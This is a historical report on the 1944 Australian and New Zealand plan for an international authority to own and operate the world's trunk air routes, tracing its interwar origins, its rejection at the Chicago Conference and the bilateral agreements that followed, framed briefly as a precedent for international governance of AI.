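# The 1944 Australian and New Zealand plan for internationally owned air routes, and its use as a precedent for international AI

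## The idea of international airlines before 1944

In 1944 the governments of Australia and New Zealand proposed that one international authority own the aircraft and run the services on the world's trunk routes, the main long-distance air routes between countries. The Chicago Conference, which met that November to settle how airlines would fly after the war, did not adopt the plan. Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to such schemes because some people now want governments to own or oversee advanced AI together. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, for example, Chesterman (2026) examines what the historian Waqar Zaidi's book about these schemes suggests about governing AI.

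### Why airliners looked dangerous

The idea of international airlines was about twenty years old by 1944, and it grew out of concern about bombing rather than travel. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, traces it to two results of the First World War: liberals' conviction that new international institutions could prevent another war, and air strategists' theory of the "knock-out blow". In this theory, a fleet of bombers could strike a country's cities without warning, break civilian morale and force a surrender within days or weeks. Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, popularized the theory in The Times in March 1922. Ten years later the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing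 the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

Civil aviation was relevant because the aeroplane was a dual-use technology. The same aircraft and crew that could carry a heavy load of passengers to a foreign capital could carry bombs or soldiers there instead. Manufacturers made a selling point of this. Frank Bowles, a Labour MP, told the Commons that almost every manufacturer's entry in the standard aircraft directory from 1932 onwards drew attention to how easily the aircraft could be converted (Hansard, 1944).

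This complicated disarmament. If every state scrapped its bombers, the state with the most airliners would have the strongest air force. Groves had worried about this in 1922, because Britain's airlines were weaker than their Continental rivals. He wanted to subsidize British airlines until they could supply a bomber fleet in wartime. Internationalists instead wanted to take airliners out of national control along with the bombers.

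Converted airliners were a serious threat only where national air forces had already been abolished. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations who published perhaps the most influential British scheme for an international air force, expected them to be greatly inferior to purpose-built fighters. The security case for taking over the airlines therefore rested mainly on the need to make disarmament last, and it was much weaker wherever states kept their bombers.

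### The proposals at Geneva and after

The fullest government plan came from France, at the League of Nations disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) would have divided aircraft by unladen weight. Only an international air transport service under the League could build or use civil aircraft above a certain weight, while states would keep the lighter ones. The League would take the heaviest bombers, station them, and organize their command as an international air force. States could hold middle-weight bombers if they undertook to lend them to the League against an aggressor, and could do as they liked with light military aircraft. The delegation left the weight limits blank, as x, y and z tons, for experts to fill in.

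The League would also have a permanent right to requisition the international airliners, and states would promise never to seize them. The plan made concessions to national interests by letting a government have a special line to its colonies if it covered the losses, and by sharing orders for new aircraft fairly among the member countries' factories.

In April the French delegation explained the airline part of its plan in a paper that the League of Nations printed as *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the globe, would own the big aircraft, decide on the routes and grant concessions. International companies would fly the routes under the unions' supervision, with pilots and managers drawn proportionally from the member states. Each union would have an assembly of all its members, a council and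 a managing committee, and would be funded by entrance fees and annual government subsidies. States would keep the airfields. The French thought the plan left the essential sovereign rights of states untouched, but that depended most on how the assembly and council would vote, which they left to be decided later.

The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932) shows that other countries also made proposals, with Denmark asking for an international air police fleet and Germany for the abolition of air forces. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, summarizes the proposals of the time as transferring bombers and large airliners to the League and restricting states to light aircraft. The French plan was somewhat milder because of its middle class of bombers. In July 1932 the conference got as far as a resolution listing an international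 regime for certain larger civil aircraft among the measures it would need, according to a later conference paper (League of Nations, 1932).

The idea made little further progress. In February 1933 Anthony Eden presented British proposals to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the newspaper report *Regulation of Aviation*. The French may not have been sincere about their plan. Davies, in *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, finds support in the French Foreign Ministry's archives for the charge that those who drew it up had no intention of disarming. In June 1935 Eden told the Commons that pressing for new talks on the subject would serve no useful purpose until a wider understanding existed, according to Hansard (1935).

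Plans from outside government were bolder. Holman describes World Airways, a corporation designed by a committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin. It would own every transport aircraft and aerodrome, fly the major routes itself and license private companies to fly minor ones. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Post offices would sell its stock to the public, and because the corporation could not insure its property against war, investors could lose money even from a war that did not involve their own country. In wartime, the signatories not at war could vote by a two-thirds majority to use the fleet against an aggressor. World Airways was much closer than the French plan to the single owner and operator that Australia and New Zealand asked for in 1944.

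Critics repeatedly objected on grounds of sovereignty. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, argued that the League would have to become a super-state before it could have an air force. The Conservative MP Harold Balfour would not give up Britain's right to develop civil aviation in its own way. George Orwell, writing in 1941, agreed that world control of the air was desirable but asked how anyone would get it when none of the great military powers would think of submitting to it. No design for the airline itself could secure their consent.

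### Zaidi's "technological internationalism"

In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), Zaidi calls the thinking behind these schemes technological internationalism. It combined the liberal belief in international organization with a belief in what modern machines and technical experts could do. Its adherents held that inventions such as the aeroplane made a new world organization both necessary and at last possible. Aircraft could link countries through trade and communication, and give an international body the means to enforce its decisions.

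Zaidi stresses that many internationalists wanted a body that could put down threats to peace by force, which they described as policing. Their model was Britain's use of aircraft to control large colonial territories at low cost, and they hoped to apply the same method to the great powers themselves. They also trusted experts more than diplomats to run the international body.

Zaidi (2011), in *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'*, covered the aviation proposals of 1920 to 1945, and the title expresses both sides of the belief. Zaidi's 2021 book follows that belief into atomic energy, the subject of the American Baruch Plan of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons from that plan in *International control of powerful technology*. Zaidi argues that the internationalists' response to the atomic bomb was based on their thinking about aeroplanes and bombing.

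Zaidi and Holman do not quite agree on what drove the schemes. Holman argues that interest in them rose and fell with internationalism and fear of the knock-out blow. Zaidi's chapter on the 1930s, *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), presents them as partly a reaction to bombing and German aviation, but also as an expression of national enthusiasm for flying and British confidence in the air. Holman's account better explains the timing, since interest peaked around the Geneva conference and sank as the League failed. But fear alone does not explain why anyone wanted the League to run an airline rather than inspect airlines or ban the larger aircraft. The French had offered their plan partly for economic reasons, to end wasteful competition and cut subsidies.

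### "Wings for Peace" and the freedom of the air

National advantage had a place in the schemes too. Zaidi (2021), in *Wings for Peace*, the chapter on wartime planning, finds that internationalists in both Britain and the United States designed their proposals to protect their own country's commercial interests. A strong international organization would safeguard British aviation and hold back the spread of American airlines. An internal British government report had said nearly as much in 1941: the world had to choose between Americanization and internationalization, and the latter would serve British interests better. (Officials often used the word for strict international regulation of national airlines, which is a good deal less than common ownership.)

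The chapter takes its title from the Labour Party's 22-page pamphlet *Wings for peace* (1944). Labour wanted to create an international air authority and internationalize commercial flying throughout the world, including internal routes in Europe. The Northern Advocate's *Internationalism Of Flying Favoured* (1944) quoted the party's two reasons for readers in New Zealand. The first was that nations, if left in control of the air, could use it as an instrument of destruction or "economic dominion". The second was that flying could bring peoples together, but only if it was organized on the same scale as the routes.

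Labour members argued for international airlines in the Commons on 29 February 1944. Bowles, who welcomed the declaration Australia and New Zealand had made at Canberra the month before, criticised the waste of the pre-war system. He said that at least fifty airlines had competed for very little traffic in Europe. He quoted a French expert's figures showing that in 1932 airlines needed a subsidy of 14½ francs for each kilometre flown and took 4.75 francs from customers. He argued that an international authority would end this waste, and that its staff, stationed in every country with extra-territorial rights, could watch for secret rearmament.

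Moelwyn Hughes, who seconded the motion, argued against the compromise of an authority that only made rules. He pointed out that the largest battleships ever built obeyed the rules of the sea, and said that what mattered in aviation was who owned and operated the aircraft. If airlines stayed national or private, he argued, governments would end up backing their own in every commercial quarrel. Group Captain Wright replied that internationalization was impossible while America and Soviet Russia opposed it. Hughes was prepared to start without them, perhaps with liberated France and Holland. This would have denied the two powers a veto, but it would also have left the world's largest fleet of transport aircraft outside the scheme and competing with it.

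Most American internationalists also believed that flying was global by nature, but they concluded that it should be regulated as little as possible, a policy they called "freedom of the air". Zaidi notes that their government and the aviation industry agreed. The dispute in the United States was over which airlines should fly abroad. A speaker told the Commons in March that sixteen companies wanted foreign routes, while Pan American Airways, which had long dominated those routes, wanted to keep its position (Hansard, 1944).

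### Aircraft and landing rights in 1944

Open competition suited the Americans, who had an advantage in transport aircraft. According to Benson's *Rivals of a Kind*, Britain and the United States had agreed early in 1942 that Britain would concentrate on combat aircraft while the United States supplied transports for both.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | Over 17,000 built, July 1940 to September 1944 | Virtually none in production; 1,400 of the American ones received under Lend-Lease |
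| Leading overseas airline, 1939–45 | Pan American: over 1.3 billion passenger-miles | British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC): 325,000 passengers, 65 million miles flown |
| New airliners | Lockheed Constellation: up to 54 passengers, range of almost 3,000 miles | Converted bombers; new designs years from service |

The two airlines' totals are in different units, but BOAC's passengers would have had to travel an average of about 4,000 miles each to match Pan American. The post-war market was also unlikely to be large enough for everybody. Bowles reckoned that fewer than 100 aircraft could carry all the air, first-class and cabin-class passengers who had travelled before the war between Britain and places more than 1,500 miles away. A small part of the American surplus could have met that demand.

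Britain did have territory, which mattered because of air law. The 1919 Paris convention gave each state complete authority over the air above its land and territorial waters, so an airline needed permission from every country it crossed or landed in. The powers could instead have treated the air like the high seas, open to all, as RBC's *Flying the World* (1994) explains. In the 1930s the British used landing sites such as Newfoundland and Bermuda to keep Pan American off the Atlantic until the airline had aircraft that didn't need to land there. In a White Paper of October 1944, summarized in *Convention Mooted* (1944), the British government itself complained that any country on a route could hold the others' services to ransom. It wanted an international authority to control fares and the frequency of services, which would have given BOAC time to catch up, but it did not adopt Labour's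 plan for common ownership.

An airline owned by all the states on a route would be foreign to none of them, which was part of its appeal to small, remote countries. Before the war Britain's Imperial Airways had flown to Australia but not to New Zealand, and New Zealanders feared that the main routes would pass them by. Benson writes that Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, played on that fear, and that New Zealand offered the airline landing rights without expecting any in return. New Zealand and Australia had neither Britain's chain of landing sites to bargain with nor America's aircraft. In June 1944 Adolf Berle, the assistant secretary of state who led American aviation policy, told two Australian representatives that only countries which had been overrun, or whose aircraft industries were weak or non-existent, would favour internationalization. One of the two reported his remarks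 in a cable, *McVey to Bruce* (McVey, 1944).

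## What Australia and New Zealand proposed

Australia and New Zealand had endorsed internationalization five months before Berle dismissed it. Their ministers met in Canberra from 17 to 21 January 1944 and signed the *Australian – New Zealand Agreement* (1944), or Canberra Agreement, which dealt mainly with defence, the peace settlement and the Pacific islands. Seven of its 44 clauses concern civil aviation, and together they fill less than a page. The proposal that the two governments took to Chicago in November was no more detailed.

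### The Canberra clauses

Under clauses 18 and 19, an international air transport authority would operate the services on the trunk routes, have "full control" of the routes, and own "all aircraft and ancillary equipment". States would create the authority by treaty, and the treaty itself would list the routes. It seems to follow that the authority could not open or abandon a trunk route unless its members changed the treaty. The Australians had earlier been willing to let the authority mark out the routes itself, as Curtin (1943), in *Curtin to Bruce*, told Stanley Bruce, who represented Australia in London. (John Curtin was the Australian prime minister.)

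Clause 21 lists what would stay national. Every country could run all the air services within its own jurisdiction, as long as it met agreed requirements on safety, mail, and landing and transit rights for the international services. Australia and New Zealand also claimed the right to build as many aircraft as their industries could manage and to supply "a fair proportion" of the staff, agencies and materials used on the trunk routes. Other countries would presumably have asked for the same.

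A country's own jurisdiction included its "contiguous territories". *Conference of Australian and New Zealand Ministers* (Evatt 1944), the Australian external affairs minister's notes for the meeting, had asked for the right to run local services to New Zealand, New Caledonia, the New Hebrides, the Solomons, New Guinea and Timor, under the authority's supervision. But the signed clause covers only a country's own territories. A flight from Sydney to French New Caledonia was therefore neither domestic nor obviously a trunk service, and the agreement has no rule for it.

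Ministers also changed their minds about who would do the flying. In October 1943 Curtin wanted the authority to have general control but to be able to let a national body manage a region or service as its trustee. Evatt's notes kept that arrangement. A committee report of 19 January, printed in the proceedings as *Conference of Australian and New Zealand Ministers* (1944), added that any such body must use the authority's flag and uniform. The agreement signed two days later neither provides for such delegation nor rules it out. The two governments may still have expected their own airlines to fly some of the trunk routes in the authority's name.

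At Chicago the plan was presented as a statement of principle. ICAO's *Chicago Conference Committees* lists New Zealand's proposal as one of four before the main committee, of which only the American and Canadian ones were draft conventions. Arthur Drakeford, the Australian minister for air and civil aviation, told the conference that the authority would own the aircraft and operate prescribed routes on behalf of all nations. He also said it should be an organ of the planned world security organization, according to *Opinions from Dominions*, a newspaper report of the speech on Papers Past. The Canberra clauses do not mention a link to the security organization, although an Australian committee had already recommended a close association of this kind.

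### What the two governments left unsettled

Australia and New Zealand did not explain how the authority would get its money, whereas the French plan of 1932 had at least proposed entrance fees and annual subsidies. The authority would have needed a fleet large enough for the world's main routes, and most of the suitable aircraft were American. The two governments did not say whether it would buy these aircraft, take them over with compensation, or order new ones.

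Australia and New Zealand also did not propose a voting system, or even an assembly or a board. Curtin had made Australia's support conditional on "adequate representation", and Bruce (1943), in *Bruce to Curtin*, reported insisting on the same thing in London, but neither man defined it. Equal votes would have let small countries decide how to use a fleet that the United States had largely built, while votes in proportion to traffic would have given the Americans the domination that Australia and New Zealand feared.

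Staffing was the most developed part of the plan. Curtin wanted each participating country to have an equitable share of the pilots, crews, ground staff, meteorologists, control officers, technicians and workshops, to avoid the "unfair preferences and discrimination" that might otherwise follow. The Canberra ministers kept the idea, calling it a "fair proportion", but gave no figure or basis for calculating one, such as population or traffic. They also did not decide who would appoint the authority's managers.

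The clauses have no rule for dividing profits or losses, and losses were more likely. An authority that had to serve remote countries would probably have needed subsidies, as Europe's pre-war airlines had, and some governments would have paid for routes that mainly benefited other countries.

Enforcement is the most serious gap. The clauses set no penalty for a government that runs its own airline on a trunk route or closes its airfields to the authority. They also lack the French plan's promise never to seize the authority's aircraft. On any day, some of the fleet would have been at airports in each large member country, probably with local mechanics and some local pilots. Australia and New Zealand could have answered that the world security organization would deal with offenders, but it did not yet exist.

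### The two aims

Drakeford gave the reasons for the policy in the Australian parliament on 29 September 1944. According to Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1944), the government wanted to protect world security against "the possible misuse of civil air fleets" and to prevent "the disastrous effects of unregulated competition" between countries trying to dominate air commerce. Drakeford did not say which parts of the plan served which aim, so this report infers the links below from how the plan would have worked.

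Common ownership served the plan's security aim, because a government could not lawfully turn airliners it did not own into bombers or troop carriers. The link with the security organization would also have made seizing them an offence against that body. But the plan protected only against misuse of aircraft on the trunk routes, because the Canberra clauses divided aircraft by route, whereas the French plan had divided them by weight. A country with a large territory, above all the United States, could have kept any number of big airliners on its domestic services.

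Aircraft factories would have stayed national as well. Bruce had told the London talks that each country's civil air strength and capacity to build aircraft would be "of supreme importance" to post-war security. Australia wanted to stop other countries using civil aviation for war, yet it insisted on expanding its own aircraft industry. In his instructions, Curtin attributed this to Australia's position as an "isolated Western community close to large coloured populations", and made it a leading principle that Australia should have civil as well as military aircraft to defend the islands to its north.

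The plan was better suited to preventing ruinous competition. With a single operator on each trunk route, no airline could undercut another, and governments would have no national airline on the route to subsidize. But an authority could have limited competition without common ownership, by deciding which national airlines flew each route and how often. Drakeford told parliament that if the proposal for common ownership failed, Australia would still press for an authority with "executive as well as regulatory powers", both to prevent ruinous competition and to improve security. The argument from competition is convincing, but the one from security is much less so, because governments or their airlines would still have owned the aircraft.

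### Secure links for remote countries

The two governments also had a more direct interest in the plan. The Southland Times of New Zealand called the proposals idealistic but noted that they came from countries weak in air power. Its editorial *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) argued that the Pacific Dominions had the most to gain from central control, especially as that control would stay in friendly hands for a long time.

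The war had shown how easily Australia could lose its air links. The fall of Singapore and Java cut the air route to Britain, and for over a year Qantas had run only a restricted service across the Indian Ocean to Ceylon and Karachi. American military aircraft provided most of the transport across the Pacific, and Drakeford warned parliament that the American terminals might soon move north of Australia.

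Ministers also feared what would happen if the Americans stayed. Shephard writes in *New Zealand's Development of an Aviation Policy* that J.G. Coates, a former prime minister who sat in New Zealand's War Cabinet, was convinced that the United States meant to dominate all post-war air trade in the Pacific. In May 1944 Evatt complained in *Evatt to Curtin (in London)* that Berle's policy would leave the way wide open for "American domination of the air".

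Australia was less willing to share its own best route. In the week that the Chicago Conference debated the plan, Drakeford (1944), in *Drakeford to Evatt*, reported that others had tried to persuade Australia to merge the service between England, Australia and New Zealand under a single authority, and that "we refused to agree to this". Australia kept its right to fly the section as far as Singapore. Drakeford later explained that Australia would join an operating body that included every Commonwealth country, but might want to fly under its own flag so long as Canada and others did. On that reasoning, an Australian minister could consistently refuse to give up a route to a few partners while offering to give it up to a world authority.

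### Four objectives in order of preference

The Canberra ministers had prepared for failure. Under clause 22, if no satisfactory international agreement was possible, they would support trunk routes that the governments of the British Commonwealth owned and operated. By August 1944 Curtin thought that opposition abroad had blocked both policies, as Curtin (1944), in *Curtin to Drakeford*, shows. Drakeford then worked out a longer list of alternatives with the New Zealanders. On 12 October Drakeford (1944), in *Drakeford to Curtin*, set out four objectives for the two delegations to pursue, in this order:

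1. An international authority owns the aircraft and operates the services on prescribed international routes.
2. If that fails, an international authority has "executive, economic, and other powers", and Commonwealth countries run the routes it assigns to them in much the same way as under the next objective.
3. If governments agree only on a technical convention, a Commonwealth corporation, wholly government-owned, preferably runs the Commonwealth's trunk routes. A Commonwealth Air Transport Council representing all the member governments oversees it.
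4. If the Commonwealth countries cannot agree on one corporation, their separate airlines fly routes that the council assigns.

The corporation came from a plan that the Australian official McVey had drawn up in London in May. *Note by Bruce of Conversation with McVey* (1944) describes it as a fast prestige service on selected strategic routes, run in addition to ordinary commercial services. Drakeford assured parliament that the Commonwealth scheme was not a bloc for competing with other countries, and that any country could join. But in private, Bruce told Curtin that McVey's proposals should either persuade the Americans that their attitude was unwise or put the Empire in a position to meet their threat of dominance (*Bruce to Curtin*, 1944). The Australian government added in a cable to the New Zealand prime minister that negotiating as a group would discourage the United States from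 dealing with Commonwealth countries one at a time (DFAT, *Commonwealth Government to Fraser*, 1944).

By giving up common ownership, the two governments would have immediately lost most of the protection against misuse. Without an international authority, they could have limited competition only within the Commonwealth. All four objectives, however, would have given Australia and New Zealand long-distance services in which they had some say. The larger aims may still have been sincere, because a fallback can include only what a government can get without the countries that have refused.

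### A service across the Pacific

The table uses a service from Sydney to San Francisco and Vancouver to show how much the four objectives differed in practice. The letter doesn't specify many of the details, so some of the answers are inferences, which the table marks.

| Objective | Owner of the aircraft | Who sets the timetable | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | The international authority | The authority, as operator (inferred) | The authority, with no rule for dividing the loss among its members (inferred) |
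| Authority with economic powers | The Commonwealth corporation for its share of the route; an American airline for the rest (inferred) | The authority limits the number of flights; the operators fix departures (inferred) | Each operator, and so the governments behind the corporation (inferred) |
| Commonwealth corporation | The corporation | The corporation, under the council's oversight (inferred) | The governments that own it, in shares still to be agreed (inferred) |
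| National airlines | Each airline (inferred) | Each airline, within the routes and services that the council assigns (inferred) | Each airline, or the government that supports it (inferred) |

The inference about the airlines' losses has some support in talks that the Commonwealth countries held at Montreal that December. They considered letting Trans-Canada Airlines fly the whole route in parallel with a joint organization of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Drakeford (1944) reported in *Drakeford to Forde* that the two operators would pool their traffic and receipts, but each would bear its own expenses and deficits. This proposal combined the last two objectives, since three governments would share one operator and Canada would keep its own.

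As an invented example, suppose the service costs £180,000 a year to run and earns £150,000. Under international ownership, the authority loses £30,000 and its members have to argue over who pays. A Commonwealth corporation would pass the same loss to the governments that own it. Under the Montreal terms, if the two operators split the receipts equally, each gets £75,000. If one spends £100,000 and the other £80,000, the first loses £25,000 and the second £5,000. Neither gains much by taking the other's passengers, but each still bears the cost of its own inefficiency.

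Two difficulties with the Commonwealth schemes also emerged at the Montreal talks. The council that the delegates agreed to set up could only review progress, exchange views and give advice, so it could not have assigned routes as the October letter required. And the route to Australia depended on American consent, because the Canadians would fly all the way only if the United States let them pick up passengers in San Francisco.

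Australia and New Zealand disagreed about where the aircraft should stop. New Zealand insisted on a stop at Auckland. Drakeford objected that this would add distance, time and cost to a service that had to compete with the Americans, and suggested that one flight in four might stop there. Under international ownership, the treaty's list of routes might have guaranteed Auckland a place, but whoever controlled the authority would still have decided how many flights stopped there.

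## How the Chicago Conference rejected the plan, and what followed

Five weeks before the conference opened, Australian ministers expected the plan to fail. In a cable of 26 September 1944, published by DFAT, they told the New Zealand prime minister, Peter Fraser, that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed common ownership of the trunk routes, and that China apparently did too. They still wanted "the most strenuous endeavours" to reach an understanding among the great powers. But they thought they had lost much ground because the conference had been repeatedly postponed and the Americans had been busy in the meantime. In a July cable, also published by DFAT, they had complained that the United States was heading for supremacy in the air through a series of bilateral agreements.

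### Supporters and opponents before the conference

Before the conference, on 21 March, the Manawatu Times' *Support for International Control of Airways* (1944) reported that the Canadian high commissioner had told Curtin that Canada would support the plan. This was wrong, or at least very loosely worded. C.D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible for aviation, had told his parliament on 17 March that Canada favoured freedom of transit subject to an international authority, which meant regulation of national airlines rather than international ownership. On 27 March Drakeford warned Curtin that the policy was "apparently not gaining the support of other nations". He thought Britain had also drifted away from it, believing that British airlines could match the Americans within four or five years. He wrote that internationalization was impossible unless the Commonwealth and the United States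 agreed on it.

The Soviet Union had moved towards the American position by August. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, announced a preliminary understanding that an international body should have only consultative and technical functions, and airline officials called this a diplomatic victory, according to the Evening Post's *American Victory* (1944). The Soviet government then stayed away from Chicago. Its news agency, Tass, said this was because Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, which it considered hostile, would attend, as the Greymouth Evening Star reported in *Civil Aviation* on 30 October. Six Soviet delegates had reached Winnipeg when they turned back, according to TIME.

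### The rival plans

Almost everyone at Chicago wanted an international body to set technical standards, but they disagreed about whether it should also have power over the airline business. On 20 October Michael Wright of the British embassy told Berle that Britain's insistence on such power and America's refusal were in "head-on collision". Berle's note of their talk, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Berle)*, is the clearest account of what divided the two governments. The table compares their positions with the other two.

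| | Australia and New Zealand | Canada | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the aircraft | The international authority | National airlines | National airlines | National airlines |
| Routes | Listed in a treaty | Allocated by the authority | Open to countries with their own traffic on the route | Agreed between governments |
| Number of flights | Set by the authority, as operator (inferred) | Set by the authority | Matched to traffic and divided by national quota | Unlimited in principle |
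| Fares | Set by the authority, as operator (inferred) | Set by the authority | International control, with minimum fares | Minimum fares, preferably agreed by the airlines |

The quotas mattered most to Britain. Suppose 600 of a route's weekly passengers board in the United States and 400 in Britain. The British plan would have given the British airline about 40 per cent of the flights, even if most passengers preferred the American airline. Some spare capacity would have let the more efficient airline win a little extra traffic. Berle suspected "equitable distribution" was a cover for diverting passengers from the airlines they wanted to use. He was willing to discuss a rule that depended only on facts, such as letting an airline add flights once its aircraft had flown full for ninety days.

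While Canada and Britain argued with the United States about how strong a regulator should be, Australia and New Zealand wanted to replace the airlines the regulator would oversee. Few people at Chicago took this seriously. A New York Times dispatch, printed in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Aviation Conference* of 3 November, reported that even the British admitted the plan had no chance. American delegates told the same correspondent that only their country could start flying at once, and that it could send a four-engined aircraft across the Atlantic every fifteen minutes as soon as the war emergency ended.

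### The debate of 8 November

Sullivan, the minister who led New Zealand's delegation, and Drakeford both called for common ownership in their opening speeches. Drakeford argued that there would be no better time, because if governments waited, airlines in many countries would become vested interests and obstruct any later attempt at international control. Berle favored waiting. He called an international organization with real power a "splendid dream" to which he would not close the door, but thought such a body should start by consulting and gathering facts, and receive more power as experience justified it. The Greymouth Evening Star printed both arguments in *Aviation Conference* on 4 November.

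The two delegations needed what Drakeford called "some manoeuvring" to get their resolution debated. The debate took place on 8 November in the main committee, sitting in effect as the full conference. Sullivan said his work on wartime supply had taught him how ruthless commercial competition was, since even the need for national unity had not restrained it. He predicted that competition between private and national interests in aviation would cause another war. Drakeford added that a world security council could work more closely with an authority that had such powers, and that supervision and sanctions would be easier to apply if all nations shared in the ownership. The Grey River Argus reported the speeches in *N.Z.-Australian Proposal* (1944), and noted that Sullivan's drew "undiplomatically hearty applause".

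Brazil then moved an amendment, seconded by Ecuador, that endorsed common ownership as an objective but called its adoption premature. According to the newspapers, the Brazilians argued that the plan lacked the unanimity it needed. Berle supported them, saying that nobody had yet made an instrument that nations could entrust with so much. The amendment passed.

Accounts of the vote differ. The Grey River Argus reported that only Australia and New Zealand voted against the amendment. The New Zealand Herald's *World Aviation* (1944) carried the same report under the heading "No support given". In 1946, a New Zealand delegation wrote that France and Afghanistan had supported the plan at Chicago. Drakeford's cable, sent within hours of the debate, largely reconciles these accounts. Afghanistan spoke strongly for the resolution, and France surprised the conference by backing it. A country could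 support the plan and still accept the amendment, because the amendment endorsed the plan's aim. But Drakeford also reported that "a number of other states dissented" from the amendment, which contradicts the newspapers. The committee voted by voice, so there is no count to check. Drakeford had a motive to make the support look wide, but the Herald's heading was certainly wrong.

The French delegate, Max Hymans, then tried to save part of the plan. According to Drakeford, Hymans asked the conference to consider applying common ownership to at least one main route, to convince the world that it could work. The newspapers reported that he asked for further study by the interim organization that the conference was going to set up. The chairman, John Martin of South Africa, ruled the proposal out of order, and Hymans reserved the right to raise it again. His proposal was probably the most practical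 of the day, since only the countries along the route would have had to consent to a trial.

### Why the plan failed

Of the explanations for the plan's rejection, American opposition has the most support in the documents. It came first, and Berle gave detailed reasons for it. According to McVey, Berle told the Australians in June 1944 that American airlines had carried 80 per cent of the world's external air commerce before the war, and that Congress would oppose any arrangement that reduced their business. He repeatedly mentioned merchant shipping, where foreign vessels carried American trade. He also wanted the United States to keep the largest possible aircraft industry, for its own defence and to help it keep the peace. An international airline could have bought American aircraft, but Australia and New Zealand wanted every country to have a fair share in supplying it.

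Domestic politics also left Berle little room to compromise. The presidential election was on 7 November, the day before the debate, and that week the Chicago Tribune had reported fears that even his own proposals would sell out American air rights. The press interpreted Roosevelt's victory as a mandate for a weak international body. Latin American countries were expected to follow the United States, and Brazil and Ecuador did, although this doesn't prove that Berle arranged their amendment.

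The Southland Times blamed national sovereignty instead, arguing in an editorial that the plan became impracticable once the Dumbarton Oaks talks, at which the great powers drafted the outline of the United Nations that autumn, had kept sovereignty intact. No country could surrender part of its sovereignty, the newspaper said, and aviation had become inseparable from defence. This was a serious problem for Drakeford, who wanted the authority to be an organ of the new security organization, especially as Roosevelt had ruled out a superstate or an international police force. But a state can use its sovereignty to admit a common airline by treaty. A month later, many governments at Chicago accepted a smaller limit on their sovereignty in this way, by promising to let one another's airlines fly over their territory. Governments could refuse on the principle of sovereignty, but commerce and defence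 better explain why they refused this plan in particular.

The Soviet Union's absence from the conference does little to explain the plan's rejection, because the Soviet government opposed the plan anyway. A world authority without the Soviet Union would have had a large gap in its network, but the Americans could reject the plan whether or not the Soviets attended. The lack of British support did more damage, because without it Australia and New Zealand could not even present common ownership as the policy of the Commonwealth.

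The plan's vagueness made it easier to put aside. According to ICAO, the subcommittees worked from the Canadian and American draft conventions rather than from New Zealand's statement of principle. Delegates could praise the aim and postpone it because they had no particular budget or voting system to vote against. But more detail would probably not have changed the result. Canada's draft was complete, and the United States rejected the economic powers it proposed too. Australia and New Zealand had worked out few details, and one of them, the sharing of jobs among nations, put the Americans off. Welch Pogue, who chaired the American Civil Aeronautics Board in 1944, recalled fifty years later that the mixed staff was the biggest objection, and compared it to the Tower of Babel.

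### What the conference created

The technical work went well. By late November ten subcommittees had finished, and 51 nations substantially agreed on practices for airworthiness, air traffic control, communications and the search for missing aircraft, according to the New Zealand delegation's report in the Evening Post's *Civil Aviation* of 27 November. Meanwhile Britain, Canada and the United States spent about ten days in confidential talks on commercial rights and failed to agree. Their main difficulty was the last of what became known as the five freedoms of the air:

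1. to fly across a country without landing;
2. to land there for fuel or repairs, without picking up or setting down traffic;
3. to carry traffic there from the airline's home country;
4. to carry traffic from there back home;
5. to carry traffic between two foreign countries.

An American airline flying from New York to Athens through London and Paris would need the fifth freedom to sell seats between London and Paris. The Americans wanted this right because planes on long routes were hard to fill without it. The British feared that the Americans would use it to take over Europe's short routes.

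The conference therefore put the freedoms in separate agreements that states could sign or ignore. The *Air Services Transit Agreement* (1944) covered the first two, and *Air Transport* (1944) covered all five. Drakeford saw at once that governments would have to settle everything else in bilateral agreements. He thought Australia could get better terms if it still had four freedoms to bargain with, so he left Chicago without signing even the transit agreement. He knew this would look odd after Australia's stand for common ownership. The cabinet authorized signature in February 1945, as Curtin had recommended in *Full Cabinet Submission by Curtin* (1945).

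The main treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), keeps the 1919 rule that each state controls its own airspace, so a scheduled international service still needs the permission of every state it enters. ICAO took over from the provisional body, PICAO, when the Convention came into force on 4 April 1947. Its Council can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote, collect figures on airlines' costs and subsidies, and decide disputes about the treaty. It can also build and run an airport if the country concerned asks. But it has no power to allocate routes, limit flights or fix fares, so it is close to the body Berle described in June.

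The Convention did much less to serve the plan's security aim. Under Article 4, states promise not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty. Article 89 preserves their freedom of action in war, which is when governments would have the most reason to convert airliners to military use.

### Bermuda and the bilateral agreements

PICAO kept trying to reach a general agreement on commercial rights. Its air transport committee worked for nine months on a draft that New Zealand was almost ready to accept. Then, in February 1946, Britain and the United States made their own agreement at Bermuda. It listed the routes, let the airlines decide how often to fly, with later review, and left fares to a conference of airlines, subject to approval by both governments. Much of this resembled what Berle had suggested to Wright in 1944, when he proposed an operators' conference on fares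 and said that the number of flights should reflect traffic over the whole route.

The news from Bermuda upset the near-agreement at PICAO. The United States would not accept a general treaty without extensive fifth-freedom rights, or any body with binding powers. PICAO's first assembly, in Montreal in May 1946, unanimously called a multilateral agreement the only suitable solution but did not produce one. In July the United States withdrew from the five-freedoms agreement and turned to negotiating directly with individual countries, as the newspaper report *Chicago Air Agreement* recorded.

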